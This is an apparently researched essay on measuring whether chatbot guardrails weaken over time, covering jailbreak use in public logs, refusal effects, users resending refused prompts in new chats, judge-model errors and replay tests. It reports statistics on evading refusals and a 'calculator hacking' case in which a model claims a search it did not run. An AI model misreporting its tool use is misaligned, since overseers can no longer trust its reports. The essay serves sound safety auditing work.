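Red-team campaigns recruit people who intend to keep attacking. Ordinary users can give up, rephrase or open a new chat after a refusal, and conversation logs record some of this. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built *WildChat*, a widely used public log, by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a website to users who agreed to let the researchers publish their chats. The log contains about a million conversations from April 2023 to April 2024.

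### Toxic messages and toxic answers in 2023

Zhao and colleagues ran two toxicity classifiers over the messages and plotted the monthly share of user and chatbot messages that were toxic. In April and May 2023, toxic answers were more common than toxic user messages. After June, the share of toxic answers fell sharply to below the users' share and kept declining. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to a model update that OpenAI released on 27 June.

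The share of toxic answers counts all answers, including those to harmless requests, so it isn't a failure rate. Dividing it by the share of toxic user messages doesn't produce one either. In April and May the result would exceed 100%, so some toxic answers must have followed messages that the classifiers hadn't flagged.

The two curves also don't show whether the filter or the requests changed. Suppose 10% of user messages are toxic. Half of these use jailbreak prompts, which get toxic answers 80% of the time, and half are plain requests, which get toxic answers 20% of the time. If no other messages get toxic answers, 5% of all answers are toxic. That share would fall to 2.6% if an update cut the two rates to 44% and 8%. It would also fall to 2.6% if the filter stayed the same but jailbreak prompts shrank from half to a tenth of the toxic messages. The users' curve would stay at 10% in both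 cases.

A small group of people could cause such a shift. Zhao and colleagues identified seven jailbreak prompts that were popular online. These appear 9,845 times in the log but come from at most 1,297 users, and 211 users sent the most common one 3,903 times.

The set of available models changed at almost the same time as the update. The researchers suspended their GPT-4 service from July to October 2023 to save money. GPT-4 had handled about a fifth of the conversations that ran on the older model versions, and some people who came to use it may have left. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, labelled refusals in a larger release of the same log. His counts imply that the old GPT-4 refused about 4% of risky opening requests and the updated GPT-3.5 about 9%. The two models received different requests, but losing GPT-4, which refused less often, could explain part of the drop in toxic answers.

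The jailbreak prompts allow a better comparison if people sent the same text before and after the update. Zhao and colleagues report only overall success rates, from 16% to 71%. Monthly rates for each prompt on GPT-3.5 alone would be much stronger evidence about the filter.

Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, also credit model updates, reporting that user toxicity stayed stable while answer toxicity fell in June 2023. Their measure, Cliff's delta, runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when neither of two periods tends to have higher scores. It was −0.217 for answers in June. For users it averaged −0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.18, so ordinary swings in user toxicity were nearly as large as the drop they credit to model updates.

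*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 chats that people had shared publicly from five chatbot services. On every service, conversations with more toxic user messages also tended to have more toxic answers (rank correlations between 0.45 and 0.66). A change in who uses a chatbot can therefore move both the user and answer toxicity curves. A milder group of users should have lowered both curves in June 2023, but only the answer curve clearly fell. This gives the update explanation some support. However, a shift away from jailbreak prompts, as in the example, would also lower only the answer curve.

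### A natural experiment with refusals

Users who met a refusal asked for different things from users who got an answer, so comparing the two groups doesn't show what a refusal does. Kireyev's method, RAW ("refusal aversion in the wild"), deals with this by using the randomness in chatbots' answers. In one log of GPT-4 Turbo, ten conversations contain the same request for a story about cartoon characters, which the model refused nine times and answered once. If chance alone determined who met a refusal, any average difference in what the two groups did next comes from the refusal.

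The method first selects conversations whose opening request has a moderation score above 0.01, which leaves out clearly harmless requests. A judge model then labels whether the first answer is a refusal. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the user sends another message, the third in the conversation, and 0 otherwise.

Most requests don't appear ten times word for word, so the method also has to compare similar ones. It describes each request, X, by its moderation score and by a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning. One statistical model uses these to predict m(X), the chance that the user would continue after an answer. Another predicts e(X), the chance that the chatbot refuses. With N refused conversations, the estimated effect of a refusal is

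τ = (1/N) × [ Σ (Y − m(X)) over refused − Σ w(X) (Y − m(X)) over answered ]

where w(X) = e(X) / (1 − e(X)). The first sum compares what refused users did with what they would probably have done after an answer. The second corrects errors in those predictions, and gives the most weight to answered requests that the chatbot was likely to refuse.

One of the nine refused conversations about the cartoon story had a predicted 29% chance of continuing. The user left, so this conversation subtracts 0.29 from the total. The user also left the one conversation with an answer, which had a predicted 37% chance of continuing. Its weight is close to 1, so it adds about 0.37 to the total to correct a prediction that was too high. Either conversation alone is weak evidence, but the log contains more than 36,000 conversations.

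Kireyev applied the method to 15 models in *WildChat* and another public log, LMSYS-Chat-1M. This gave 19 estimates, because some models appear in more than one set of conversations. Thirteen of the estimates are reasonably precise. In seven of these, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points, and the other six show no clear effect. The adjustment matters a lot for some models. For Koala-13B, an early open model, it shrinks the raw gap from 21 points to 3, because people who send risky requests are more likely to stop anyway.

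The method can still give wrong results if something outside the measured features affects both the refusal and the user's next step. In a sensitivity analysis, only a factor that more than tripled the odds of a refusal could overturn six of the 13 estimates, while a weaker one could overturn the other seven.

Users may also differ in how they react to refusals. For the same version of GPT-4o, the estimated drop from a refusal was 7.6 points in general traffic but only 2.9 points in a sample made up entirely of risky requests. The confidence intervals overlap (2.7 to 12.6 and 1.5 to 4.4), so the difference may be chance. If it is real, refusals discourage casual users more than people who came with a risky request, and that kind of selection can make an unchanged guardrail appear to weaken. For GPT-3.5, the estimate was an increase of 8.2 points, though the interval runs from −5.9 to +22.2.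 Kireyev attributes the increase to persistent users who retried what the model had refused.

Between November 2023 and March 2024, the refusal rate of one dated version of GPT-4 Turbo in the logs rose from 8.4% to 25.4%. A change in requests may explain the rise, although an auditor with only the monthly rates might have concluded that OpenAI had tightened the filter. When Kireyev added the date to the information used to predict refusals, the predictions barely improved, which suggests that people were sending different requests. This isn't conclusive, because the text of a request can itself indicate roughly when someone sent it. In the three largest samples, 85% to 96% of the closely matched pairs came from the same month, so there are few direct comparisons across months.

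### What people send after a refusal

When users continued the conversation after a refusal, 58.3% of their next messages retried or rephrased the request. Jailbreak attempts and other escalation, such as manipulation or threats, made up 19.5% of next messages after a refusal and 6.5% after an answer.

These labels come from a single judge, GPT-5.4 mini, and Kireyev doesn't report their accuracy. The judge labeled all 3,046 messages that followed a refusal and a sample of 2,000 that followed an answer. The percentages leave out empty messages, which some users sent to make the chatbot try again. These made up 13.0% of messages after a refusal and 0.7% after an answer. Counting them would lower the 19.5% to 17.0%.

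A bigger problem is that this comparison, unlike the main estimates, doesn't match refused requests with similar ones that weren't refused. The refused requests were riskier on average, so the people who sent them may have been more likely to escalate whatever the chatbot did. The two groups also contain different mixes of models, but that can't fully explain the gap, which is just as clear for GPT-3.5 alone (17.3% and 4.6%). The tripled share is therefore good evidence that requests after a refusal are different, but weaker evidence that the refusal caused the difference.

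Kireyev's figures imply that about 27.5% of users refused by the GPT-4 Turbo version above would have continued after an answer, while 14.1% continued after the refusal. The table gives a rough calculation for 1,000 such users, combining these rates with the overall shares of jailbreak attempts and escalation.

| | If answered | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Users who send another message | 275 | 141 |
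| Jailbreak attempt or escalation | 18 | 28 |
| Anything else | 257 | 113 |

The refusal halves the number of follow-up messages, but the number of jailbreak attempts and escalations increases. Other users leaving wouldn't be enough to explain this. If all 18 users who would have escalated anyway had stayed and only other users had left, escalations would make up 13% of the remaining messages, not 19.5%. The rest must come from users who escalated because of the refusal, or the refused users must have been more inclined to escalate from the start.

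A refusal therefore seems to change both which users continue and what they ask. Suppose a filter lets through 15% of jailbreak attempts and escalations and 2% of other follow-ups. Its failure rate on follow-ups would be 2.8% after an answer and 4.5% after a refusal, even though it treats each message the same way. If a developer makes the filter stricter on first messages, more follow-ups will come after refusals, and the failure rate on second requests may rise for that reason alone.

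### Starting again in a new conversation

RAW counts users as gone if they send no further message in the same conversation, but some of them have only opened a new one. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) traced this behaviour in 275,635 requests for stories from *WildChat*, 43.5% of them sexually explicit or similar, by linking prompts that were edited versions of one another. When a prompt had an earlier version, that version was in a different conversation 94.2% of the time. Most of these edits were unrelated to refusals, but an analysis that treats each conversation separately would miss nearly all of them.

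Of the sensitive prompts that followed a refusal, 17% repeated the same text within two hours, compared with 8% of those that followed an answer. For the average user, resending a refused prompt avoided another refusal about 36% of the time. Among users who had tried resending both in the same conversation and in a new one, the resent prompt avoided refusal 28% of the time in a new conversation and 7% in the same one.

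If attempts were independent, five resends would get at least one answer 81% of the time in new conversations and 30% of the time in the same conversation. An unchanged guardrail could therefore appear to fail more often if users learned to resend requests in new conversations. These figures count any response that isn't a refusal, including those in which the chatbot may have toned the story down.

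This result seems to conflict with Salmani and Lewis's experiment, in which answers became less safe as a conversation continued. But their simulated user could change the wording, and many of the later answers came after an unsafe one, whereas the resends in *WildChat* repeat the same text after a refusal. Both results would make sense if chatbots tend to repeat what they did earlier in a conversation, whether that was refusing or giving a harmful answer. Jordan's randomised experiment only partly supports this idea, since an earlier refusal made some models less likely to answer a later request and others more likely.

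The comparison between new and old conversations isn't randomised either, because users chose where to resend each prompt. Comparing each user with themselves removes lasting differences between people, but users may have stayed in the same conversation for prompts that the model nearly always refused and started a new one for prompts that had worked before. *WildChat* also ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as separate services, so a new conversation might have used a different model.

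Restarting also affects any chart of failures by conversation depth. Depth resets when a user opens a new chat, so the first message may be that person's fifth attempt, and failures that come from persistence then appear at depth 1. If more users start over, the failure rate can rise at depth 1 and fall deeper in the conversation, even if the guardrail hasn't changed.

Deshmukh and colleagues also found that when linked versions of a story prompt included jailbreak instructions, the earliest version already contained them in 83.1% of cases. They conclude that users typically start with a jailbreak instead of adding one after a refusal. That seems to conflict with the escalation in Kireyev's data, but the 83.1% figure may be too high because of how Deshmukh and colleagues linked prompts. They grouped prompts whose first 300 tokens shared enough short word sequences. If a refused user put a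 long block of jailbreak text in front of the request, the new prompt could look unrelated to the old one and count as the earliest version of a new story.

### New users or changed habits

A chatbot's user population can change over months because individual users change or because different people arrive. Hicke and Tomlinson separated the two for Microsoft's Bing Copilot in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026). They followed 11,905 users who appeared between April and September 2024 and had not used the chatbot in the previous three months. They compared these users' histories with a random sample of about 1,000 conversations a day.

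Individual users changed little over their time on the service. The complexity of their messages, measured by sentence length, rose by 6–10%, and the share of completed tasks rose by 0–2%. The changes in the whole population were about three times as large, and the differences between frequent and occasional users were about ten times as large. Frequent users already behaved differently from occasional users in their first conversations. People who joined later also differed from those who joined earlier, so new arrivals caused most of the population's change.

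If the same holds for people who seek harmful answers, a shift in requests over several months would mostly reflect a change in who is using the chatbot, with little adaptation by individual users. There is some evidence for this. Jailbreaks usually appear in the first version of a story prompt, which is consistent with a stable habit, despite the problem with linking. Creo and colleagues also found that the complexity of user messages barely changed over time, and they argue that this is evidence against an escalating arms race. But they measured features such as vocabulary and how well the text compresses, which could stay the same if people switched from a jailbreak prompt that no longer works to an equally complex one that does.

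The Copilot study provides little evidence about this group, because it measured neither refusals nor harmful requests. Its averages could easily hide a change in a small minority of users. If 1% of users tripled their rate of some behaviour and everyone else stayed the same, the average would rise by only 2%. Hicke and Tomlinson also warn that users may change in opposite directions, so that the changes cancel out in the average.

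The timescale also differs, because they compared the first quarter of each user's active days with the last. Someone who spends ten minutes rewording after every refusal, from the first week to the last, would show no trend. Stable habits over months are therefore compatible with the rapid adaptation within a session that the logs of refused users suggest.

An auditor can apply the same approach to a guardrail by grouping users by the month they joined. If the failure rate rises in the whole population but stays flat within every group, new arrivals are the likely cause. If it also rises among people who have been there throughout, new arrivals can't be the whole explanation, and the auditor has to consider a weaker filter, user adaptation and milder users leaving. This method requires a reliable way to identify users. *WildChat* provides only scrambled internet addresses, which can split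 one person into several users or combine several people into one. Deshmukh and colleagues merged addresses with very similar prompts, but this may also have merged strangers who copied the same text.

### What logs leave out

Logs can supply the realistic rates of drop-out, retrying and escalation that simulated users lack. But they contain only the requests that people chose to send. They omit requests that people dropped because they expected a refusal, and requests that people took to another company's chatbot after being refused. If a stricter filter drives people away, the failure rate among those who remain doesn't show what happened to the others.

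RAW also works least well for the firmest refusals, because it needs cases in which the same model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers similar requests. If a model always refuses a request, there are no answered conversations to compare with. Llama 2 13B Chat refused 68% of the risky requests it received, and for nearly half of them the predicted chance of refusal was above 90%, which left too little variation for a precise estimate. The measured effects therefore come mostly from borderline requests, and people who ask for something much more dangerous may react differently.

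The people in public logs aren't typical users either. Hicke and Tomlinson found that *WildChat* users most resemble the heaviest users of Copilot, and that later parts of the log contain many automated prompts built from templates. *WildChat* users also knew that the researchers would publish their chats. In *ShareChat*, people chose which conversations to make public, so embarrassing requests and uninteresting refusals may be less likely to appear. Developers have far more representative logs, along with account data that would make individuals easier to follow, but outsiders usually can't check their analyses.

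Of the user messages in *WildChat* that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged as toxic, 88.5% were sexual. A fall in toxic answers is therefore mainly evidence about sexual content, and guardrails against helping with weapons, for example, could have weakened over the same period. The classifier also might not flag a polite request for dangerous instructions.

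## When the scoring method changes

A false trend appears when the judge's errors change, and because harmful answers are usually rare, a small change is enough. A classifier that misses polite but dangerous requests won't create one as long as it keeps missing the same share of them.

Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 harmful requests and 50 of the answers are harmful, so the true failure rate is 5%. The judge catches 90% of the harmful answers, which is 45, and wrongly flags 1% of the 950 safe ones, which is 9.5 on average. The measured failure rate is 5.45%. Then an update makes the judge wrongly flag 4% of safe answers instead of 1%. It still catches 45 harmful answers but now flags 38 safe ones, so the measured rate rises by about half, to 8.3%, even though the guardrail hasn't changed.

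The measured rate M follows the formula from Chouldechova and colleagues, where α is the true failure rate and TPR and FPR are the shares of harmful and safe answers that the judge flags:

M = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Collecting the terms with α gives M = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α, so

α = (M − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 5% both before the update, (5.45 − 1) / (90 − 1), and after it, (8.3 − 4) / (90 − 4). Epidemiologists call this correction the Rogan-Gladen estimator and use it to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

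The auditor has to use the judge's current error rates. With the old false positive rate of 1%, the corrected figure after the update would be 8.2%, hardly different from the uncorrected one.

### How many answers people need to label

To estimate the judge's error rates, people label a sample of answers that the judge has also labelled. The answers people call harmful give the TPR, and the ones they call safe give the FPR, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes. A random sample of 1,000 answers from the example would contain about 50 harmful answers and 950 safe ones.

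The correction uses the human labels inefficiently. If the updated judge scores 10,000 answers and people label another 1,000, the corrected failure rate has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. The auditor would get a slightly smaller standard error by ignoring the judge and reporting the failure rate in the labelled sample.

| How the auditor uses 1,000 human labels | Standard error |
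|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 0.8 points |
| Human labels only | 0.7 points |
| PPI++ | 0.5 points |
| 400 labels on flagged answers, 600 on the rest | 0.4 points |

PPI++ starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust them:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate in sample)

The weight λ depends on how good the judge is and is about 0.5 in this example. Suppose people find that 5.6% of the sample is harmful, while the judge flags 9.1% of the sample and 8.3% of all answers. The sample probably contains slightly too many harmful answers, so the estimate drops to 5.6 − 0.5 × (9.1 − 8.3) = 5.2%.

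The method in the last row of the table works best because more than half of the flagged answers are harmful, compared with about one in 180 of the unflagged answers. The auditor estimates the harmful share of each group separately and weights it by the group's size. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) keeps the Rogan-Gladen formula but divides the labelling effort to shorten the confidence interval. In the example, most of the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, so extra labels on safe answers would help most.

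The Rogan-Gladen formula becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close, because it divides by the difference between them. If a judge flags 60% of harmful answers and 40% of safe ones, a 1-point error in the measured rate becomes a 5-point error in the corrected rate. If the two rates are equal, the judge's labels contain no information about the failure rate.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) gives an example in which correcting for judge errors made a comparison less accurate. Two judge models marked two other models' answers to exam questions, so the study measured accuracy, not safety. In biology, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Both judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers, and their raw labels put it about 12 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 22 or 33 points behind,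 depending on the judge, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

An auditor who compares two versions of a chatbot could make the same mistake by labelling answers from only one. Fiedler recommends reporting TPR − FPR for each model, and drawing a weaker conclusion if this value is low or differs much between the models.

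### Perspective API and the HELM rankings

Perspective API is a free toxicity classifier from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, and researchers long used it to measure how often language models produce toxic text. Jigsaw retrained it over the years, often without announcing it. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues measured how the retraining affected scores by rescoring old text in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023).

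Researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that its creators had scored by September 2020. In February 2023, Perspective API classed 11,676 of the openings as toxic, down from 21,744, although the text had not changed. Many of the old scores were plainly wrong. For example, the score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The newer version was probably more accurate in such cases, but even an improvement in scoring breaks a time series.

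They then rescored stored text from the 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark run by Stanford researchers. HELM had kept the score each model received when it was added, so models added at different times could have scores from different versions of the classifier. Rescoring changed the share of toxic outputs for 13 models and the rank of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved the most, from 35th to 23rd, as its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Microsoft's TNLG v2 7B dropped two places even though its share stayed at 9.6%.

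The ranks make the problem look larger than the scores do. No model's share changed by more than about 1.7 points, and text-curie-001 passed 12 others only because so many had nearly the same score. But HELM was less than six months old at the time. For one detoxification method, a measure of worst-case toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6% when identical text was again rescored, only months after the method's paper was accepted. A year-long guardrail audit could easily pick up a change of that size and attribute it to the guardrail.

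### How well judges do on attacks and long conversations

Most audits now use language models as judges, and papers usually check these judges by measuring how often they agree with people. *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday conversations with text and images, compared Claude Opus 5.5 with manual safety labels on 300 multi-turn interactions and found 89.7% agreement. *MUSE* (2025), which generates multi-turn attacks, compared GPT-4o with three annotators on 500 answers and found 88.8% agreement, but it used the score threshold that gave the highest agreement on those same answers.

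A judge that agrees with people on 90% of answers isn't accurate enough to measure a failure rate of 5%. It is wrong about 10% of the answers, twice as many as are harmful, and a judge that called every answer safe would agree with people 95% of the time. Similar average scores don't show that a judge is accurate either, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. In *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), GPT-4.1's average safety score on one type of conversation was 2.77 from the judge and 2.81 from people, but the check also covered only 50 outputs.

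Cohen's kappa adjusts for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, Llama Guard agreed with people on 79% of Qwen3-8B's answers, but kappa was only 0.12. On Llama 3.1 8B, agreement was 93% and kappa was 0.83. The same judge was therefore little better than chance for one model and good for the other. Two other judges gave attack success rates about 30% apart for Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, so an auditor who switched between them could see a large change in a model that hadn't changed.

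*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested five kinds of attack on four open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests, and collected 6,642 human labels. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless answers, four widely used judges were right about 57% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Changing the threshold didn't help much. For one judge, the area under the curve ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, where 0.5 is chance.

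These figures describe difficult answers, because people labelled only those that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. Clear refusals, which are easy to label, mostly dropped out. That may explain why other papers find agreement near 90%. If 900 of 1,000 answers are refusals that the judge always labels correctly and it gets 57% of the other 100 right, its overall accuracy is 95.7%. But those 100 answers determine the failure rate. (The paper's counts also imply that 78% of the flagged answers were harmless, while its percentages give 78% as harmful. The counts seem more likely to be right, since the paper also says that labels became rarer as harmfulness increased.)

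Adding judges may not fix this, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Three of the four judges had an accuracy of 51% to 59% overall, but only 17% to 30% on answers that all the others got wrong. The unanimous verdicts of Owiredu-Ashley's three judges are therefore weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be.

Attackers can also unintentionally benefit from a judge's mistakes. One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* generates many answers and keeps the one a judge rates most harmful, which favours false alarms. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

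### Errors that change with depth

In the opening example, an update raised the judge's false alarm rate. The rate could also rise without an update, from 1% at the first answer to 4% at the twentieth, and a chart by depth would then make the guardrail appear to weaken even if it hadn't. Later answers may be longer, with more sentences for the judge to flag by mistake, and they may give partial help, which is harder to classify than a refusal.

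The best evidence that extra context can affect a judge comes from assistants with memory, not from long chats. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied office assistants that store information from earlier tasks and may reveal it to the wrong person. The researchers sent the same requests to assistants with and without memory. Claude Sonnet 3.5 judged the answers, and a human annotator checked 855 pairs.

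| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe according to the annotator | 9.7% | 20.7% |
| Unsafe according to the judge | 13.3% | 33.6% |
| Judge's true positive rate | 95% | 99% |
| Judge's false positive rate | 4.5% | 16.5% |

Memory made the answers less safe, but the judge's labels nearly doubled the measured effect, from 11 points to 20. In 31 of the 159 disagreements, the judge cited information that the answer didn't contain. The judge flagged one answer for revealing details about a patient who appeared only in the retrieved notes.

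Al-Tawaha and colleagues also report that violations become more common as memory accumulates. They argue that the judge can't have caused this trend, because none of its error types depends on how much the assistant has stored. That seems too confident, because the judge's false positive rate almost quadrupled between no memory and some. Comparing that rate at short and long memories would be a more direct check. Context may not always have a large effect, though. In *TAF-MED*, the judge agreed with physicians almost as often at later turns as at the first.

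A judge given only one answer can miss harm spread over several, and such misses probably become more common as the conversation gets longer. This can hide a real decline in the guardrails. But giving the judge the conversation can also make the guardrails appear to weaken when they haven't.

The two ways of scoring also measure different things. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of spoken dialogues, asks its human raters to consider all the turns, not only the last. This makes sense for labelling a whole dialogue, but if an auditor labelled each conversation this way at every depth, one harmful answer could make it count as unsafe from then on, and the curve would rise even if the risk stayed constant. To measure risk at a given depth, the judge should read the earlier messages but label only what the newest answer adds.

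An auditor can test whether a judge follows that instruction by attaching the same plain refusal to the end of short, long, harmless and harmful conversations. The refusal is safe in every case, so any difference in how often the judge flags it comes from the conversation before it.

### Keeping the scoring constant

The auditor should store every answer with its request, the earlier messages, the date, and the versions of the model and the judge, so that a new judge can score the old answers again. In the opening example, the old judge scored the early answers at 5.45%. If the new judge scores both those answers and the later ones at 8.3%, the whole rise comes from the change in scoring.

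For benchmarks that keep adding models, Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring a small control set each time, and rescoring everything only if the control set's results have changed. However, rescoring can't undo a change in how an auditor collected the answers. For example, AI Watchman now has a retry rule, but its first runs contain no retries to score.

For the main series, one frozen judge should score every period, with the same weights, instructions, settings and threshold. An open-weight model is the safest choice because the auditor can keep a copy, whereas a hosted service can change or disappear. Perspective API, for example, will stop working after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and nobody will then be able to score old or new text with it.

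Even if the judge is frozen, its error rates can change when the chatbot's answers change. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing only the style of the answers could add up to 24 percentage points to the share of harmful answers a judge missed. If a new chatbot version had that effect in the opening example, the judge would catch 66% of harmful answers instead of 90%. The measured rate would then fall from 5.45% to 4.25%, and the guardrail would seem to improve only because the chatbot's writing style had changed.

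People therefore need to label a random sample of answers from every period, including answers that the judge did not flag. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects success rates by multiplying them by the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. After the update in the example, that share is 54%, so the corrected rate is 54% of 8.3%, or 4.5%. This correction removes false alarms but leaves out harmful answers that the judge missed.

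Human standards can drift too, as annotators change or gain experience. The auditor can limit this by giving the same people answers from all periods, shuffled and without dates, under one written policy. A second person should relabel some of the answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that its researchers reviewed 90 of their contractors' assignments and agreed with 95% of the labels. That agreement is high, but the remaining 5% is as large as the share of failures in the example.

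For some harms, an exact test can replace the judge. Al-Tawaha and colleagues placed unique strings in an agent's credential files and counted a violation whenever one appeared in its replies, files or tool logs. A search for a fixed string gives the same result on the same text every year, but it can't detect dangerous medical advice.

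## Planning a test that can tell the causes apart

Suppose a developer updates a chatbot in June, and its failure rate rises from 4% in May to 8% in July. An auditor who can still use both versions draws a random sample of harmful requests from each month and sends both samples to both versions. One frozen judge scores all the answers.

| Failure rate | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompts (May) | 4% | 4% |
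| New prompts (July) | 8% | 8% |

The two versions fail equally often on the same prompts, so the rise comes from the July requests, which are harder to refuse. The replay directly measures the two mixed rates that a decomposition can only calculate, but it doesn't explain why the requests changed.

Now suppose the new system fails on 12% of the new prompts and the other three rates stay the same. The new prompts are still harder for both versions, and they also exploit a weakness that only the new system has. An anchor set of May prompts would not reveal this weakness, because both versions fail on 4% of those.

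The auditor also needs harmless prompts, preferably ones that look a little like harmful requests, to tell a moved threshold from a loss of sensitivity. If a higher threshold doubled the failure rate from 4% to 8%, false refusals would fall from 5% to about 2%.

The table gives the likely cause of each pattern. Each arrow runs from the old system to the new one.

| Failures, old prompts | Failures, new prompts | False refusals | Likely cause |
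|---|---|---|---|
| 4% → 4% | 8% → 8% | 5% → 5% | The new requests are harder to refuse |
| 4% → 8% | 4% → 8% | 5% → 5% | The new system is less sensitive |
| 4% → 8% | 4% → 8% | 5% → 2% | The new system has a higher threshold |
| 4% → 4% | 8% → 12% | 5% → 5% | The new requests are harder, and some exploit a weakness specific to the new system |
| 4% → 2% | 8% → 4% | 5% → 5% | A better filter faces harder requests, so the logged rate stays at 4% |
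| 8% → 4% | 4% → 8% | 5% → 5% | Each set contains prompts that someone selected for beating one version |
| 4% → 4% | 4% → 4% | 5% → 5% | If the logs show a rise, the replay is missing something, or the original scoring changed |

The prompts can also get harder while the filter gets weaker. If the new prompts double the old system's failure rate from 4% to 8%, and the new system doubles the failure rate on the old prompts, the new system's failure rate on the new prompts could be 12% or 16%. It would be 12% if the two effects add up in percentage points, and 16% if the new system doubles the failure rate on both sets of prompts. Neither result by itself shows that the new prompts target the new system.

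*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019), an early study of offensive-language classifiers, produced the selection pattern in the sixth row. The researchers asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that a classifier would label safe, retrained the classifier on them, and repeated the process. They then tested each version on each round of messages, using a score that combines precision and recall. On the second round, the first retrained classifier scored 0 and the second scored 64.4. On the third round, the first scored 32.1 and the second scored 0. The zeros occurred because a message entered a round only if the classifier under attack had missed it. An auditor with only the third round might have concluded that retraining made the classifier worse. The May and July samples should therefore include requests that the chatbot blocked as well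 as ones that got through.

### Running the four cells fairly

A request from the middle of a conversation comes with earlier answers from whichever system was in use at the time. If the new system gave a harmful answer earlier in a July conversation, both versions may fail when tested on the follow-up, and the table would then make the requests look like the cause. The auditor should analyse opening messages separately. If the results differ for later messages, the auditor can look for the reason by running an experiment with randomised conversation histories.

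The auditor should also run all four cells over the same days and in random order. Kaplan found that readings of one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. If the auditor ran the old system on one server and the new one on another, up to about 3 points of an apparent 4-point change could come from the servers. The auditor should also run each version twice on the same prompts as a null test.

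### OpenAI's replay of old conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger replay at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took ChatGPT conversations from an existing model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the next model write the answer. An automated grader checked the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed content and lying about tool use. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series.

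After releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI could replay two sets of prompts on it, one from GPT-5.4's users and one from GPT-5.2's. These two replays correspond to the right-hand column of the two-by-two table. OpenAI also tested the replay itself by comparing GPT-5.4's replayed answers to its own users' prompts with the real answers it had given those users.

The replay environment caused larger errors than the change in prompts. The worst case was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. With a perfect replay environment, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the replay's sampling pipeline and the live product's, which they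 have since addressed. An auditor should likewise check that the new system's replayed answers to new prompts reproduce the logged failure rate before interpreting any other cell. If they don't, something is missing from the replay.

Replaying old prompts on a new model helped predict what would happen after release. For misbehaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the types of disallowed content where OpenAI also had a test set of deliberately difficult prompts, the replay was right 92% of the time and the test set 54%. The replay was less good at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, its predictions were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, partly because many rates did stay the same.

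Williams and colleagues also found that the typical category varied more within a single deployment than between one deployment and the next. Updates to the system prompt may cause some of this variation. Samples from one week in May and one week in July could therefore differ for reasons that have little to do with the June update, so each sample should cover several weeks.

Outside auditors rarely have recent logs, but they can replay public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 *WildChat* conversations on five OpenAI models. The resulting failure rates were within a factor of about 11 of the real ones 95% of the time. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but far too coarse to detect a doubling in the live product. In the related tests by Williams and colleagues, predictions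 of which of two models would do better, based on *WildChat* prompts, were correct 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *WildChat* also ends in 2024, so it can't supply the new prompts that the two-by-two design needs.

### If the old version is no longer available

An auditor who has lost access to the old version still has its logged answers to the May prompts, which the current judge can score again. Suppose the old system failed on 4% of these, and the new system fails on 4% of the May prompts and 8% of the July prompts. The update didn't make the system worse on May's requests, but the auditor can't tell how often the old system would have failed on July's. If it would have failed on 8% of them, the change in requests explains the whole rise. If it would have failed on 4%, the update introduced a weakness that shows up only on the July prompts.

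If some July prompts closely resemble May prompts, the auditor can narrow this down by comparing their logged answers, at least roughly. The auditor can also send both samples to an unchanged open-weight model. If this model also fails more often on the July prompts, they are probably harder in general. If it doesn't, the result is less informative, because users may have adapted their wording to the audited chatbot in ways that may not work on another model.

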